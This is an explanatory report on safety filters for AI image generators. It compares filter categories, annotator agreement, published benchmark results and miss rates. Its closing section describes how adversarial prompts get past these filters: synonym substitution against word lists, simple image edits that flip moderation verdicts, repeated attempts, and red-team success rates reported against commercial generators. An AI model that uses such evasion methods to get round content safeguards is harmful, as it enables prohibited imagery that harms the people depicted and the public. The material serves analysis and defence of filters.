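Some companies now publish much of what Stable Diffusion's developers hid. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists 14 filter categories, including violence, with numerical codes that can appear when a request is refused. For most categories, separate codes show whether the system blocked the prompt or the generated image.

Developers can use the codes to diagnose false positives. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, mkcoder reported that Imagen had blocked a close-up of "John Smith", a man with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The error code means "Celebrity" in Google's table, so the ordinary name was the likely cause. Another developer, AlanKrueger, could not edit a fantasy card illustration of an elf and suspected that the drawing's bare skin had triggered the filter. Two of his four codes mean "Sexual", which fits his guess. Boykis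 had no such information about why her dolphins were blocked.

The other two codes stand for "Prohibited content", which Google's table defines only as a request for prohibited content. A category called "Other" covers miscellaneous safety issues. Google also withholds the confidence scores of some sensitive internal filters. An app builder can learn from the table that a violence filter exists and when it has acted, but not the filter's exact boundary, which an evader would want to know.

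Filters that run on a user's own device are still hard to keep secret. Willison (2024) discussed instructions stored in Apple's software as plain text, which people could read without a dictionary attack. One appeared to belong to a safety filter for an image generator. It was for a language model to label a text as safe or unsafe, and it listed 12 unsafe categories, including gore, violence and self-harm.

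Rando and colleagues had also asked developers to publish regular reports on their filters' known weaknesses. OpenAI partly does this in its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which gives failure rates for separate subjects. That system checks requests and pictures against a policy, so it has no short list of phrases to recover. OpenAI says it has also moved its evaluations away from "raw taxonomy-matching" and towards the risk of real harm from a picture. An app builder would therefore learn less from a list of category names than they would have for Stable Diffusion, because the filter can treat two pictures in the same category differently. The builder would also need to see the policy the model applies.

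## Where do categories of unsafe imagery come from?

The Stable Diffusion filter looks only for sexual content because its developers chose 17 sexual concepts. People chose every filter's categories, often for a purpose other than checking generated pictures. Q16's category "inappropriate" comes from a psychology experiment, and *UnsafeBench* took its categories from one company's rules for its customers.

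### From moral ratings to "inappropriate"

Q16 is named after Question 16 in a standard questionnaire for people who publish datasets. The question concerns content that is offensive, insulting or threatening, or that might otherwise cause anxiety. Answering it by hand for a very large collection is slow and error-prone, so *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) proposed using CLIP to find pictures that might be inappropriate. The researchers tried this on two image collections, ImageNet and OpenImages. They wanted to help dataset creators describe what they were publishing, but other researchers now use Q16 to decide whether generated pictures are safe.

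The labels came from *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018), a collection built for experiments in moral psychology. It contains 2,941 photographs and 820,525 judgments from 2,716 people. The judgments covered eight qualities, including how pleasant and how morally wrong a picture was, with an average of about 35 judgments per quality for each picture. Q16 uses the moral ratings, which people in the United States gave on a scale from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy").

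Pictures with an average rating below 2.5 became examples of inappropriate content and, according to Qu and colleagues, those above 3.5 became examples of acceptable content. The pictures in between got no label. When in use, though, Q16 has to classify every picture as inappropriate or acceptable, including the kind that people rated near the middle.

An average also hides disagreement. A picture averages 2.2 if eight people rate it 2 and two rate it 3, but also if six rate it 1 and four rate it 4. Q16 would learn from both pictures as equally good examples of inappropriate content, although four of the ten raters found the second one fairly moral.

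A rater might reasonably give a photograph of a war crime a 1 because of the act it shows and still want newspapers to print it, since raters were not deciding whether a website should show the picture. The collection also contains almost no explicit nudity, because it came from a project with aims other than filtering images. Q16 was trained on it and is therefore poor at recognising pornography, so researchers usually run it together with NudeNet.

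To compare Q16 with other classifiers, Qu and colleagues had to match "morally negative" to more specific categories. They checked which topics the psychologists' collection covered, such as harm, inequality, degradation and deception, and concluded that Q16 should handle nine of their eleven categories, all except sexual content and spam. One of the nine was health, where Q16's F1 score on real photographs was only 0.144, which is unsurprising because few people would call a picture of a clinic immoral.

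### One company's rules as a research standard

Those eleven categories come from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E as of April 2022. They are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that what people consider unsafe varies with cultural background. They adopted the policy to have a single definition that other studies already used.

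The policy limited what customers could make with a new product, and some of its categories make sense mainly in that setting. "Political" covers politicians, ballot boxes and protests. "Public and personal health" covers ill people and the treatment, prevention and diagnosis of disease. A company may have good reasons to stop its generator from producing fake protests or misleading medical pictures. But *UnsafeBench* applies the same definitions to real photographs from the web, where a picture of a protest may be ordinary news. Its annotators labelled as unsafe 171 of the 413 real photographs in the political group and 86 of the 403 in the health group.

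A language model also influenced which pictures the test contains. Qu and colleagues had Vicuna-33b write ten examples for each category, then searched for pictures using 158 terms taken from these examples and the policy's wording. Vicuna's examples include nail-biting for self-harm, vaccination for health, and the skull and crossbones for hate. The annotators could still label such a picture safe, but the search terms determined which pictures they saw.

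The policy left open how to label an unsafe picture that fitted several categories and how to treat art. The researchers recorded only the main category, and they judged pictures by content and intention regardless of artistic form. They noted that it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in a work of art.

OpenAI rewrote its policy in January 2024, but the 2022 categories are still used in research data. *UnsafeBench* is one source of training data for *SingGuard* (2026), a guard model from the Chinese technology company Ant Group. The SingGuard team mapped the labels from each source onto its own default list, which has 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 specific types of risk. Seven of the dimensions cover harmful content, and the eighth is "benign content". Animal abuse and politically sensitive content each have their own dimension. Others, such as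 cybersecurity and information manipulation, are included because the model also checks written conversations.

Language models did much of the relabelling. If a model confirmed the mapped label, the team kept it. Several models labelled the remaining pictures and texts, and the team discarded any that the models could not agree were safe or unsafe. On examples that people had labelled, this procedure was over 90% accurate at telling safe from unsafe. Discarding disputed examples makes the labels more consistent, but it removes some of the cases where the choice of definition matters most.

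### What three commercial services look for

Many app builders buy image checks from a large company instead of training their own classifier. The table compares the main categories that three such services currently document.

| Subject | OpenAI moderation | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes, explicit and suggestive | Yes, "adult" and "racy" |
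| Violence | Yes, with a separate score for graphic violence | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | Yes, three categories | No main category | No |
| Hate | Text only | Hate symbols | No |
| Harassment | Text only | No | No |
| Drugs, alcohol, tobacco, gambling | No | Yes | No |
| Disturbing scenes | No separate category | Yes | No |
| Medical images | No | No | Yes |
| Pictures altered to be funny or offensive | No | No | Yes, "spoof" |
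| Form of the result | Score from 0 to 1 | Confidence score | One of five likelihoods |

All three cover sexual content and violence, but only Amazon's covers hate in pictures. OpenAI added image support with a model based on GPT-4o, which it introduced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. Only 6 of the service's 13 categories apply to images. According to OpenAI's current guide, a picture sent without text gets a score of 0 for hate, whatever it shows. A developer could easily take this to mean that the picture contains no hate, but a separate field in the response lists the kinds of input each score applies to.

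OpenAI's definitions also account for context inconsistently. The sexual category excludes sex education and wellness, but the violence category covers any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for fiction or news. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. This fits the definition, but a film review site would have little reason to block the frame. OpenAI tells developers to use the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions.

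Google Cloud defines its "medical" label as the likelihood that a picture is a medical image. The label describes the subject of the picture rather than any harm, but a Google Cloud blog post includes it among four "inappropriate content types". The "adult" label covers nudity as well as pornography, while "racy" is for milder material such as skimpy clothing. An anatomical photograph could plausibly trigger both "medical" and "adult". A children's game might use the "medical" label to block pictures of surgery, while a nursing school could use it to allow pictures that also score high for "adult".

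Amazon Rekognition's content moderation service once had four main categories (explicit nudity, suggestive content, violence and visually disturbing content) and 18 subcategories. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced six more categories in *Amazon Rekognition adds support for six new content moderation categories* (2020): drugs, tobacco, alcohol, gambling, rude gestures and hate symbols. The announcement lists social media, broadcasting, advertising and online shopping as uses. These uses probably explain why the service checks for wine glasses and cigarettes, which are legal but which broadcasters and advertisers often have to restrict.

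A category can also cover less than its name suggests. A 2023 AWS presentation listed only three labels under "Hate Symbols": Nazi Party, White Supremacy and Extremist. A picture that mocked an ethnic group without showing any such symbol would have matched none of them. AWS has since replaced that version of the list.

Even one company can use different lists for different products. SafeSearch has five categories, compared with 14 for Google's Imagen filter.

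### How far people agree

Once developers have chosen categories, people have to decide which pictures belong in them. Researchers often measure how well these annotators agree with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs who give a picture the same label, averaged over all pictures. Pₑ is the share that would match if the annotators assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

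Suppose annotators label 40% of pictures unsafe and 60% safe. Two random labels would match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If the annotators actually agree 75% of the time, kappa is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48.

The kappa for *UnsafeBench* is almost the same, at 0.47 (0.49 for real photographs and 0.46 for generated pictures). Three of the researchers did the labelling, partly because recognising hate symbols takes expertise and partly to avoid exposing others to the pictures. Two of them labelled each picture safe, unsafe or "not applicable", and the third voted when they disagreed. Judging from how common each final label is, that kappa corresponds to agreement on roughly two thirds of the pictures. The researchers later removed the "not applicable" pictures, many of them blurry or illegible, so agreement on the rest may have been better.

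How much raters agree about an image depends heavily on its subject. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos of the Greek research centre CERTH had eight people rate 1,500 generated pictures, with at least four ratings for each. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was about 0.85 for violence and sexual content and 0.80 for self-harm, but only 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech.

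The annotators rated each kind of harm separately as absent, mild, moderate or extreme. They had to consider how graphic the picture was and whether it seemed to promote what it showed. Their instructions distinguished, for example, between documenting a hate incident and promoting one. Whether a picture promotes hate is much harder to judge than whether it contains blood. The annotators disagreed about a picture of a rally with British flags because the flags alone did not make it hateful, so they had to decide whether the rest of the scene suggested hostility towards outsiders.

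These values are not directly comparable with the one for *UnsafeBench*. The CERTH pictures came from ordinary news captions and from prompts designed to produce severe violations, so many of them were probably easy to classify. The CERTH annotators also rated one kind of harm at a time, while the *UnsafeBench* annotators gave a single verdict across eleven categories.

All eight CERTH annotators had a Greek cultural background. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that explicit content is unambiguous enough for such a group to label adequately, but acknowledge that background affects judgments of stereotypes and hate speech. People from one culture are likely to recognise and miss the same stereotypes, so a kappa of about 0.6 may overstate how well a more varied group would agree.

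### Accuracy by whose labels?

Studies usually calculate a filter's accuracy by treating annotators' labels as correct. If the annotators often disagree, even a careful person would not get a perfect score.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the limit. Assume that every picture has a correct label, safe or unsafe, and that each annotator independently chooses it with probability a. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 75% of the time, as in the example above, a is about 0.85. The majority vote of three such annotators is right about 94% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate annotator would match that vote on only about 81% of the pictures.

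A filter that matched 90% of the labels in such a test would therefore agree with the annotators more often than another competent person does. It might be better at finding the correct label, or it might have learned these particular annotators' habits, and we can't tell which from the score. For hate and stereotypes there may be no single correct label, so the model may overstate how reliable the labels are. If one filter beats another by a few points on test sets like this, that is weak evidence that it is better.

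A study's results also depend on how strong a rating must be for a picture to count as unsafe. Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted even mild ratings as unsafe, although their instructions defined "mild" as a connection that "requires interpretation". Under this rule, 34.1% of the pictures made from prompts for harmful stereotypes counted as hate speech. Treating mild ratings as safe would reduce the share to 10.4%. Among the pictures made from prompts for gore, the same change would reduce the share counted as violent only from 89.2% to 85.2%.

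The cutoff between safe and unsafe also changes a filter's measured accuracy. When the researchers counted mild ratings as safe, Amazon Rekognition's precision for sexual content fell from 64.7% to 50.2% and its recall rose from 70.7% to 81.5%, even though the filter and the pictures stayed the same.

Some apparent errors occur because a model's definition of "unsafe" differs from the benchmark's. GPT-4V did better on *UnsafeBench* when its prompt defined the unsafe categories, so at least part of its lower score without those definitions came from this difference rather than from misidentifying what was in the pictures.

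App builders may not have even a disputable figure for how well a filter performs on images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the moderation model's performance in all 13 categories, but only on text, so builders have to test it on images themselves.

Even near-perfect agreement on a label doesn't determine whether a filter should block the picture. The CERTH annotators agreed closely on which pictures were sexually explicit, but nobody asked them which ones a museum, a dating app or a school should show.

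### Why keep a fixed list?

Fixed categories have practical advantages even when people disagree about them. First, they help a service keep its decisions consistent. If two moderators or two versions of a filter use the same definition of "graphic violence", the service can compare their decisions and notice when one starts applying the definition differently. Qu and colleagues could compare eight classifiers only because they tested all of them against the same list of categories, even though some of those categories were debatable.

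Fixed categories also make filtering faster, because a small classifier can return its scores without reading a policy or writing out its reasoning. Even the SingGuard team, whose model can apply rules that an operator supplies at run time, writes that in most high-volume moderation the policy is stable and the content is clear, so a direct judgment is reliable enough and much faster. Longer reasoning often adds little accuracy in such cases.

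Fixed categories also make a filter easier to audit. An outsider can test each category separately and report its error rates, and a user who appeals can learn which rule the picture supposedly broke. OpenAI recommends keeping category scores for audit trails and for sending pictures to human reviewers. Audits and appeals don't work well if the categories are secret, as they were for Stable Diffusion, or as vague as "morally negative".

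The main objection is that one list cannot suit every service. SingGuard notes that rules vary between products and regions and change over time. A classifier with a fixed list keeps applying the definitions it learned. A vendor may also change the list. When AWS moved customers to version 7 of Rekognition's labels in 2024, it added categories and renamed existing ones. It advised customers to check how the old labels matched the new ones, since a rule that looked for an old name might no longer work.

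Vendors usually respond by having the classifier describe the picture and letting the customer decide whether to allow it. AWS suggests writing different rules for different countries, audiences and times of day. A broadcaster could allow alcohol after a certain hour, and a game company could block blood but not weapons. This removes much of the objection when services disagree only about which labels to allow.

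It helps less if the list lacks a distinction the customer needs. None of the three services has a main category that separates news photographs of a massacre from pictures celebrating one. AWS also lets customers train their own moderation models, but a newspaper would have to collect and label examples of both kinds. Its editors might disagree about the labels.

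## How much harmful imagery do filters miss?

A filter can miss most pictures of a particular kind of harm even when it has a category for that harm. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had eight annotators rate generated pictures for five kinds of harm, then used the ratings to test OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. Nobody had designed the pictures to fool a filter, so the results show what these systems miss without deliberate evasion.

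The 1,500 pictures came from five generators that anyone can download: FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and two community-modified versions of Stable Diffusion. Each generator made 50 pictures from ordinary news captions and 50 intended to show each of the five harms. Every system scored every picture for every harm. A picture counted as violating if the annotators' average rating was at least "mild", and a system flagged it if the system's score exceeded 0.5.

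Two models share the name "ShieldGemma". *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original, which was built from language models and moderates text. The CERTH study cites *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a vision-language model that Google made for both photographs and generated pictures. ShieldGemma's weak results in the CERTH study therefore don't come from using a text filter on images.

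Each cell in the table gives precision (%), recall (%) and AUC-ROC.

| Harm | OpenAI moderation | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2 / 30.4 / 0.92 | 64.7 / 70.7 / 0.83 | 10.0 / 20.1 / 0.50 |
| Violence | 93.4 / 68.6 / 0.94 | 93.7 / 63.4 / 0.81 | 59.3 / 37.2 / 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 93.3 / 14.9 / 0.95 | 17.5 / 64.9 / 0.71 | 9.4 / 58.5 / 0.68 |
| Hate speech | 3.5 / 4.3 / 0.49 | 100 / 6.8 / 0.53 | 22.4 / 56.0 / 0.64 |
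| Stereotypes | 5.2 / 8.2 / 0.47 | 0 / 0 / 0.49 | 9.9 / 31.7 / 0.46 |

About 184 of the pictures were sexual. Based on the reported percentages, OpenAI's service flagged 57 pictures as sexual, 56 correctly, and missed about 128. Rekognition missed only about 54 but wrongly flagged about 71. Both did better on violence, although OpenAI's service still missed about 160 of roughly 516 violent pictures and Rekognition missed about 190. These figures have some sampling uncertainty. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the share of sexual pictures that OpenAI's service caught runs from 24.0% to 37.6%.

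A filter can miss a picture because its threshold is too high, because it has no category for the harm, or because it fails to recognise what the picture shows. Changing a setting can fix only the first of these.

### A cautious threshold

OpenAI's service missed about 70% of the sexual pictures, although its AUC-ROC of 0.92 shows that it usually scored sexual pictures higher than harmless ones. Many of the missed pictures must have scored higher than most harmless ones but still below 0.5. The gap was even wider for self-harm, where the service caught only 14 of about 94 pictures despite an AUC-ROC of 0.95.

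Unlike precision, AUC-ROC doesn't depend on how rare violations are. Giakoumoglou and colleagues therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the filter's average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. Random scores would give about 0.12 for sexual content and 0.06 for self-harm, the shares of such pictures in the test. OpenAI's service scored 0.77 and 0.66. An app builder could probably catch many more violations by lowering the threshold without false alarms far outnumbering them, but would need labelled pictures from their own service to choose the new threshold.

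The study concludes that the systems' limitations persist at every threshold. That is true for stereotypes but overstated for OpenAI's scores on sexual content and self-harm.

Some of the misses also reflect the study's decision to count mild pictures as violations. About 60 of the 128 sexual pictures that OpenAI's service missed were rated only mild, which could mean a suggestive pose without nudity. Counting mild pictures as safe raises the service's recall to 44.4%, which means it still missed more than half of the pictures that the annotators considered clearly sexual.

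Rekognition's AUC-ROC figures need more care. If a filter gives the same score to every picture it does not flag, its AUC-ROC is

(1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2

For violence, Rekognition's recall was 0.634 and its false positive rate was about 0.022. The formula then gives 0.81, the published figure, and it also reproduces the published values for sexual content and hate speech. The study therefore seems to have had no separate scores for the pictures below Rekognition's threshold. If so, its AUC-ROC can't show whether a lower threshold would help, or whether OpenAI's service really ranks pictures better.

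### Harms outside the filter's list

Adjusting a filter's threshold doesn't help if the filter isn't designed to detect the harm. OpenAI's hate categories apply only to text, and ShieldGemma 2's default policies cover only sexual content, violence and dangerous content such as bomb-making instructions. None of the three systems has a category for stereotypes. When OpenAI's service or ShieldGemma 2 lacked the right category, Giakoumoglou and colleagues say they used the system's highest score across all its categories.

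This makes some of the recall figures misleading. ShieldGemma 2 appears to have found 56.0% of the hateful pictures, the best result of the three, but it flagged about 585 of the 1,500 pictures. Flagging the same number at random would have caught 39%. Some of the hateful pictures it caught beyond that 39% may also have been violent. Its stereotype result appears to come from the same 585 or so flags, and there it did slightly worse than random flagging.

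OpenAI's results for hate and stereotypes are harder to interpret. The published figures imply that its service flagged about 290 pictures in each test, almost all of them wrongly. But both tests used the highest score across all the service's categories, so each should have flagged at least the 380 or so pictures that it flagged for violence alone. Near-chance results are to be expected from a service without the right categories, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

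Rekognition has a category for hate symbols, and all of the roughly 16 pictures it flagged for hate were hateful. It missed more than 200 other hateful pictures, probably in part because many hateful scenes contain no listed symbol. It has no main category for self-harm. Its results imply that it flagged about 349 pictures for self-harm and about 349 for violence, so the study probably used the same violence score for both. That would explain why Rekognition found 64.9% of the self-harm pictures but was wrong about more than four in five of the pictures it flagged for self-harm.

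Older classifiers have wider gaps. In *SafeVision*, which introduces a guard model of the same name, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them and Microsoft's Azure moderation service on six image collections, each covering one kind of harm. NudeNet's accuracy was 0.438 on NSFW pictures and zero on the other five collections. Q16 scored 0.765 on pictures of hanging but only 0.065 on NSFW pictures, because its training data contained almost no nudity. Azure scored 0.883 on NSFW pictures and zero on weapons, cigarettes and gunmen.

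An accuracy of zero suggests that these collections contained only violating pictures, because a filter that never flags anything would still be right about any safe ones. If so, the scores measure recall and leave out false positives. A zero for weapons also isn't necessarily a fault, since many services allow pictures of weapons.

Researchers often run Q16 and NudeNet together so that each detects some of what the other misses. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.665 for the pair across the categories it covers.

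### Failure to recognise

ShieldGemma 2 has a policy for sexual content, but its AUC-ROC of 0.50 for that category is no better than guessing. It flagged about 370 pictures as sexual and was right about only 37 of them. In Google's own test, however, it had 87.6% precision and 89.7% recall.

Differences in definition explain little of this gap. Google's policy covers explicit acts and erotic nudity, while the CERTH annotators also counted suggestive pictures, but excluding the mild pictures raised the AUC-ROC only to 0.51. Google's test pictures came from its own generation process, similar to the one that produced some of the training data, so they may have suited the model unusually well. An error in the CERTH study could also be responsible, such as using the score for a different policy. The model did much better on violence, so it did not fail in every category. Until someone repeats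 the test, the result is weak evidence of how well ShieldGemma 2 recognises sexual content.

The evidence that classifiers fail to recognize harmful images is clearer for hate symbols. When Qu and colleagues reviewed the hateful pictures in *UnsafeBench*, they found 58 that both Q16 and GPT-4V had classified as safe. These included tattooed swastikas and a well-known antisemitic caricature. Both classifiers were supposed to cover hate, and two of the three prompts given to GPT-4V defined it.

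Text inside an image also causes filters to miss harmful content. Giakoumoglou and colleagues published examples that got past all three systems, some with overt references to hate groups. They suggest that filters may miss part of the message when the lettering is misspelled or distorted, as it often is in generated images. *ShieldGemma 2* lists harm from combining text and imagery among the problems its model does not address.

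Stereotypes are the hardest case because even people often disagree about them. Adding a category to the filter's list would not be enough, because the filter would have to identify the group shown and determine whether the picture demeans it.

### Real and generated pictures

Qu and colleagues had found a similar imbalance between harms two years earlier. *UnsafeBench* contains about 10,000 pictures with a usable label, half from the web and half from a gallery of mostly Stable Diffusion images. The researchers tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models, giving each vision-language model three prompts and taking the majority answer. The average F1 was about 0.76 for sexual content and 0.77 for shocking content, but only 0.50 for self-harm, 0.43 for harassment and 0.35 for hate. Missing categories can't explain the low scores, because the researchers scored each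 classifier only on the harms it was meant to cover.

The Stable Diffusion filter checks only for sexual content. Its overall F1 score in that category was 0.785, second only to GPT-4V's 0.847, even though it uses a short list and hand-set thresholds. It scored noticeably lower on generated images, which it was built to check. The table shows the F1 scores for sexual content.

| Classifier | Real pictures | Generated pictures |
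|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's NSFW Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

Training data partly explains the pattern. NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real pictures and did worse on generated ones. MultiHeaded, the small five-category classifier, was trained only on generated pictures and did better on them. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, also scored considerably higher on generated pictures, so they are not harder for every classifier. The size of each difference is only approximate, because F1 also depends on the share of violating pictures, which may have differed between the real and generated sets.

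Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the generated pictures the classifiers missed had a painterly style or were grids of small pictures. To test whether these features caused the misses, they took 40 real sexual or violent photographs that the classifiers had recognised. They made versions of each in an increasingly strong oil-painting style, and others arranged as grids of 4, 9 or 16 small pictures. After removing cases where the editing had changed the content, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations.

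NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally became less accurate as the style grew stronger and the grids larger. Because each variation kept the original content, this is better evidence that style and grid size cause the drop in accuracy than the comparison between web and gallery pictures. However, the test was small, and it counted a painted version of an unsafe photograph as equally unsafe, though a museum might consider the painting less so.

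Generated pictures also differ from one another. Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran OpenAI's service on a larger set of pictures from the same five generators. For pictures intended to be sexual, the table shows how many the service flagged in the larger set and how many the annotators considered sexual in the smaller sample.

| Generator | Sexual according to annotators | Flagged as sexual by OpenAI |
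|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 66.0% | 10.4% |
| Community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 54.0% | 45.8% |
| Community version of Stable Diffusion XL | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36.0% | 10.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32.0% | 10.6% |

If the smaller sample is representative, OpenAI's service caught most of the sexual pictures from one community model but only about one in six from FLUX.1-dev. The annotators saw 50 of these pictures per generator, but sampling error alone could hardly explain so large a gap. FLUX.1-dev's pictures may have been less explicit and so more likely to fall below the threshold.

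The study uses the flagged shares as a minimum estimate of each generator's harmful output, which is reasonable because the service is rarely wrong when it flags a sexual picture. But the study also treats the flagged shares as confirmation that the community models are more prone to explicit content, although the annotators found the most sexual pictures from FLUX.1-dev, which is not a community model. A filter that misses different shares of each generator's pictures can't reliably rank the generators. For the same reason, a developer can't assume that recall measured on one generator applies to another.

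Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the services miss so much harmful imagery because they were trained mainly on real photographs. This is plausible, but their test included no real violating photographs for comparison, and neither OpenAI nor Amazon took part in it.

### Newer filters

Training on generated pictures can help. Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA, called PerspectiveVision, on most of their labelled pictures, and it reached an F1 of 0.844 on the rest. On a separate set of 800 generated pictures, its F1 was 0.675, higher than GPT-4V's 0.577 but well below its score on the first test.

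*SafeVision* shows a similar drop. Its model reached 92.0% and 91.3% accuracy on two collections that Xu and colleagues had assembled, but only 71.4% on *UnsafeBench*. For the first collection, they kept a picture in a harm category only if four vision-language models agreed that it belonged there, which probably removed many difficult cases. On *UnsafeBench*, GPT-4o scored 70.3%, and two specialised guard models, LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3, scored 61.6% and 48.4%.

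About 60% of the labelled pictures in *UnsafeBench* are safe. If the test kept that proportion, a program that called every picture safe would have been about 60% accurate, which is better than Llama Guard 3. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many violations a filter misses, and recall could be low despite the paper's 71.4% accuracy.

Low scores on *UnsafeBench* are also partly due to its labels. When Google's team relabelled some of the benchmark's pictures under the ShieldGemma 2 policies, many that had counted as unsafe became acceptable. So few violent or dangerous pictures remained that the team reported false positive rates for those two categories instead of F1. For sexual content, ShieldGemma 2 had the best F1 of the models tested, at 64.2%, compared with its 88.6% on Google's own test set.

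A model can also avoid misses by flagging almost everything. On Google's violence test, GPT-4o mini caught every violating picture, but only 40.2% of the pictures it flagged were violations. About a third of the roughly 500 pictures were violent, so it must have wrongly flagged about 70% of the acceptable ones. By contrast, OpenAI's moderation service had few false alarms but many misses in the CERTH study.

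A complete commercial system may miss far less than a single moderation service. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, about 1 in 21 prompts got past the safeguards, excluding those for which the generator itself produced something safe. This rate is not directly comparable with the recall figures above, because OpenAI's system can also stop a request before any picture exists. An app builder who adds a moderation service to an open generator doesn't get those other layers.

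## Why can adversarial prompts get past a filter?

Filters miss many violating pictures even when nobody is trying to fool them. A user who wants a prohibited picture can look for those misses with adversarial prompts, which are written so that the generator makes the picture and the filter doesn't stop it. Such prompts exist because the filter and the generator are usually separate models trained on different data, so the generator can respond accurately to a request that the filter scores as harmless.

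### Different words, same picture

A list of forbidden words blocks a prompt only if it contains one of them. The generator works from the prompt's embedding, which reflects its meaning, so many wordings can lead to much the same picture.

*Latent Guard*, by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, measured how much synonyms weaken a word-list filter. The test used unsafe prompts about 578 harmful concepts and an equal number of safe prompts. A word list containing all 578 concepts classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. Replacing the harmful term in each unsafe prompt with a synonym reduced this to 54.9%, barely better than guessing. Because the safe prompts stayed the same, the share of unsafe prompts that the list caught must have fallen by about 51 percentage points.

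Adding every synonym to the list would also block harmless requests. A list that included "shoot", for example, would block a request for a fashion shoot.

More advanced safeguards can also share a weakness. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers at Mindgard, an AI security firm, used the same prompt to get sexual and violent pictures from both ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok.

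### Gaps in the output filter

An output filter checks the finished picture instead of the prompt, but an adversarial prompt can still get past it by producing a harm the filter wasn't built to detect. If the filter relies on one embedding of the whole scene, it can also miss a small violating part of the picture.

A public filter is also easier to study, because anyone can test it without a company noticing. Someone who wants to evade a commercial filter could practise on a substitute model. However, *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that attacks transfer less well when the substitute differs from the target in design or training data.

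A July 2026 audit by Alecci and colleagues found that people can change a filter's result without knowing how it works. They sent 1,000 pornographic pictures to OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google SafeSearch, which flagged 91.2%, 96.2% and 98.5% of them, respectively. They then made simple edits to the pictures and counted how many of the flagged ones each service now accepted.

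One fixed edit changed 44.0% of Rekognition's verdicts, 8.1% of OpenAI's and 6.3% of Google's. Two other fixed edits changed between 0.8% and 4.2% of verdicts. An edit with adjustable strength changed more than 30% of verdicts at all three services while keeping the pictures moderately similar to the originals.

The edit that changed 8.1% of OpenAI's verdicts on pornography changed 34.7% of its verdicts on the sexual, violent and self-harm pictures in *UnsafeBench*. Plain pornography probably scores far above the service's threshold, while a borderline picture needs only a slight change to fall below it. Verdicts on self-harm were the least stable of the three categories, which fits the CERTH finding that the service gave many self-harm pictures scores below 0.5.

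The audit counted only changes from unsafe to safe. Edits that moved scores up and down at random would also push some borderline pictures below the threshold, and the researchers did not report how many accepted pictures the services flagged after the same edits. The results also apply mainly to websites that check uploads, because a hosted generator filters its output before the user receives the picture and can edit it.

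### Trying again

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if a user can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of attempts.

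| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |

Halving the chance per attempt only means that the user needs about twice as many attempts for the same result.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If 2% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, repeating one randomly chosen prompt 50 times would still give a 2% chance of success, while trying 50 different prompts would give 64%. Users can also learn from refusals, which may raise their chances on later attempts.

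White Circle, an AI security company, used automated attacks to test how often image generators would produce prohibited nudity. According to EURweb, the attacks succeeded in 20.7% of attempts on Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and 9.5% on Nano Banana 2. Among OpenAI's models, they succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, 3.3% on GPT-Image-2 and 13.3% on the older DALL·E 3. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) gives a figure of 13% for OpenAI's generators in general, which probably comes from the DALL·E 3 result.

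An attempt counted as a success if at least one of its three pictures broke the nudity rules. If the three pictures were independent, a success rate of 7.8% per attempt would mean that about 2.7% of pictures broke the rules, and a rate of 20.7% would mean that about 7.4% did.

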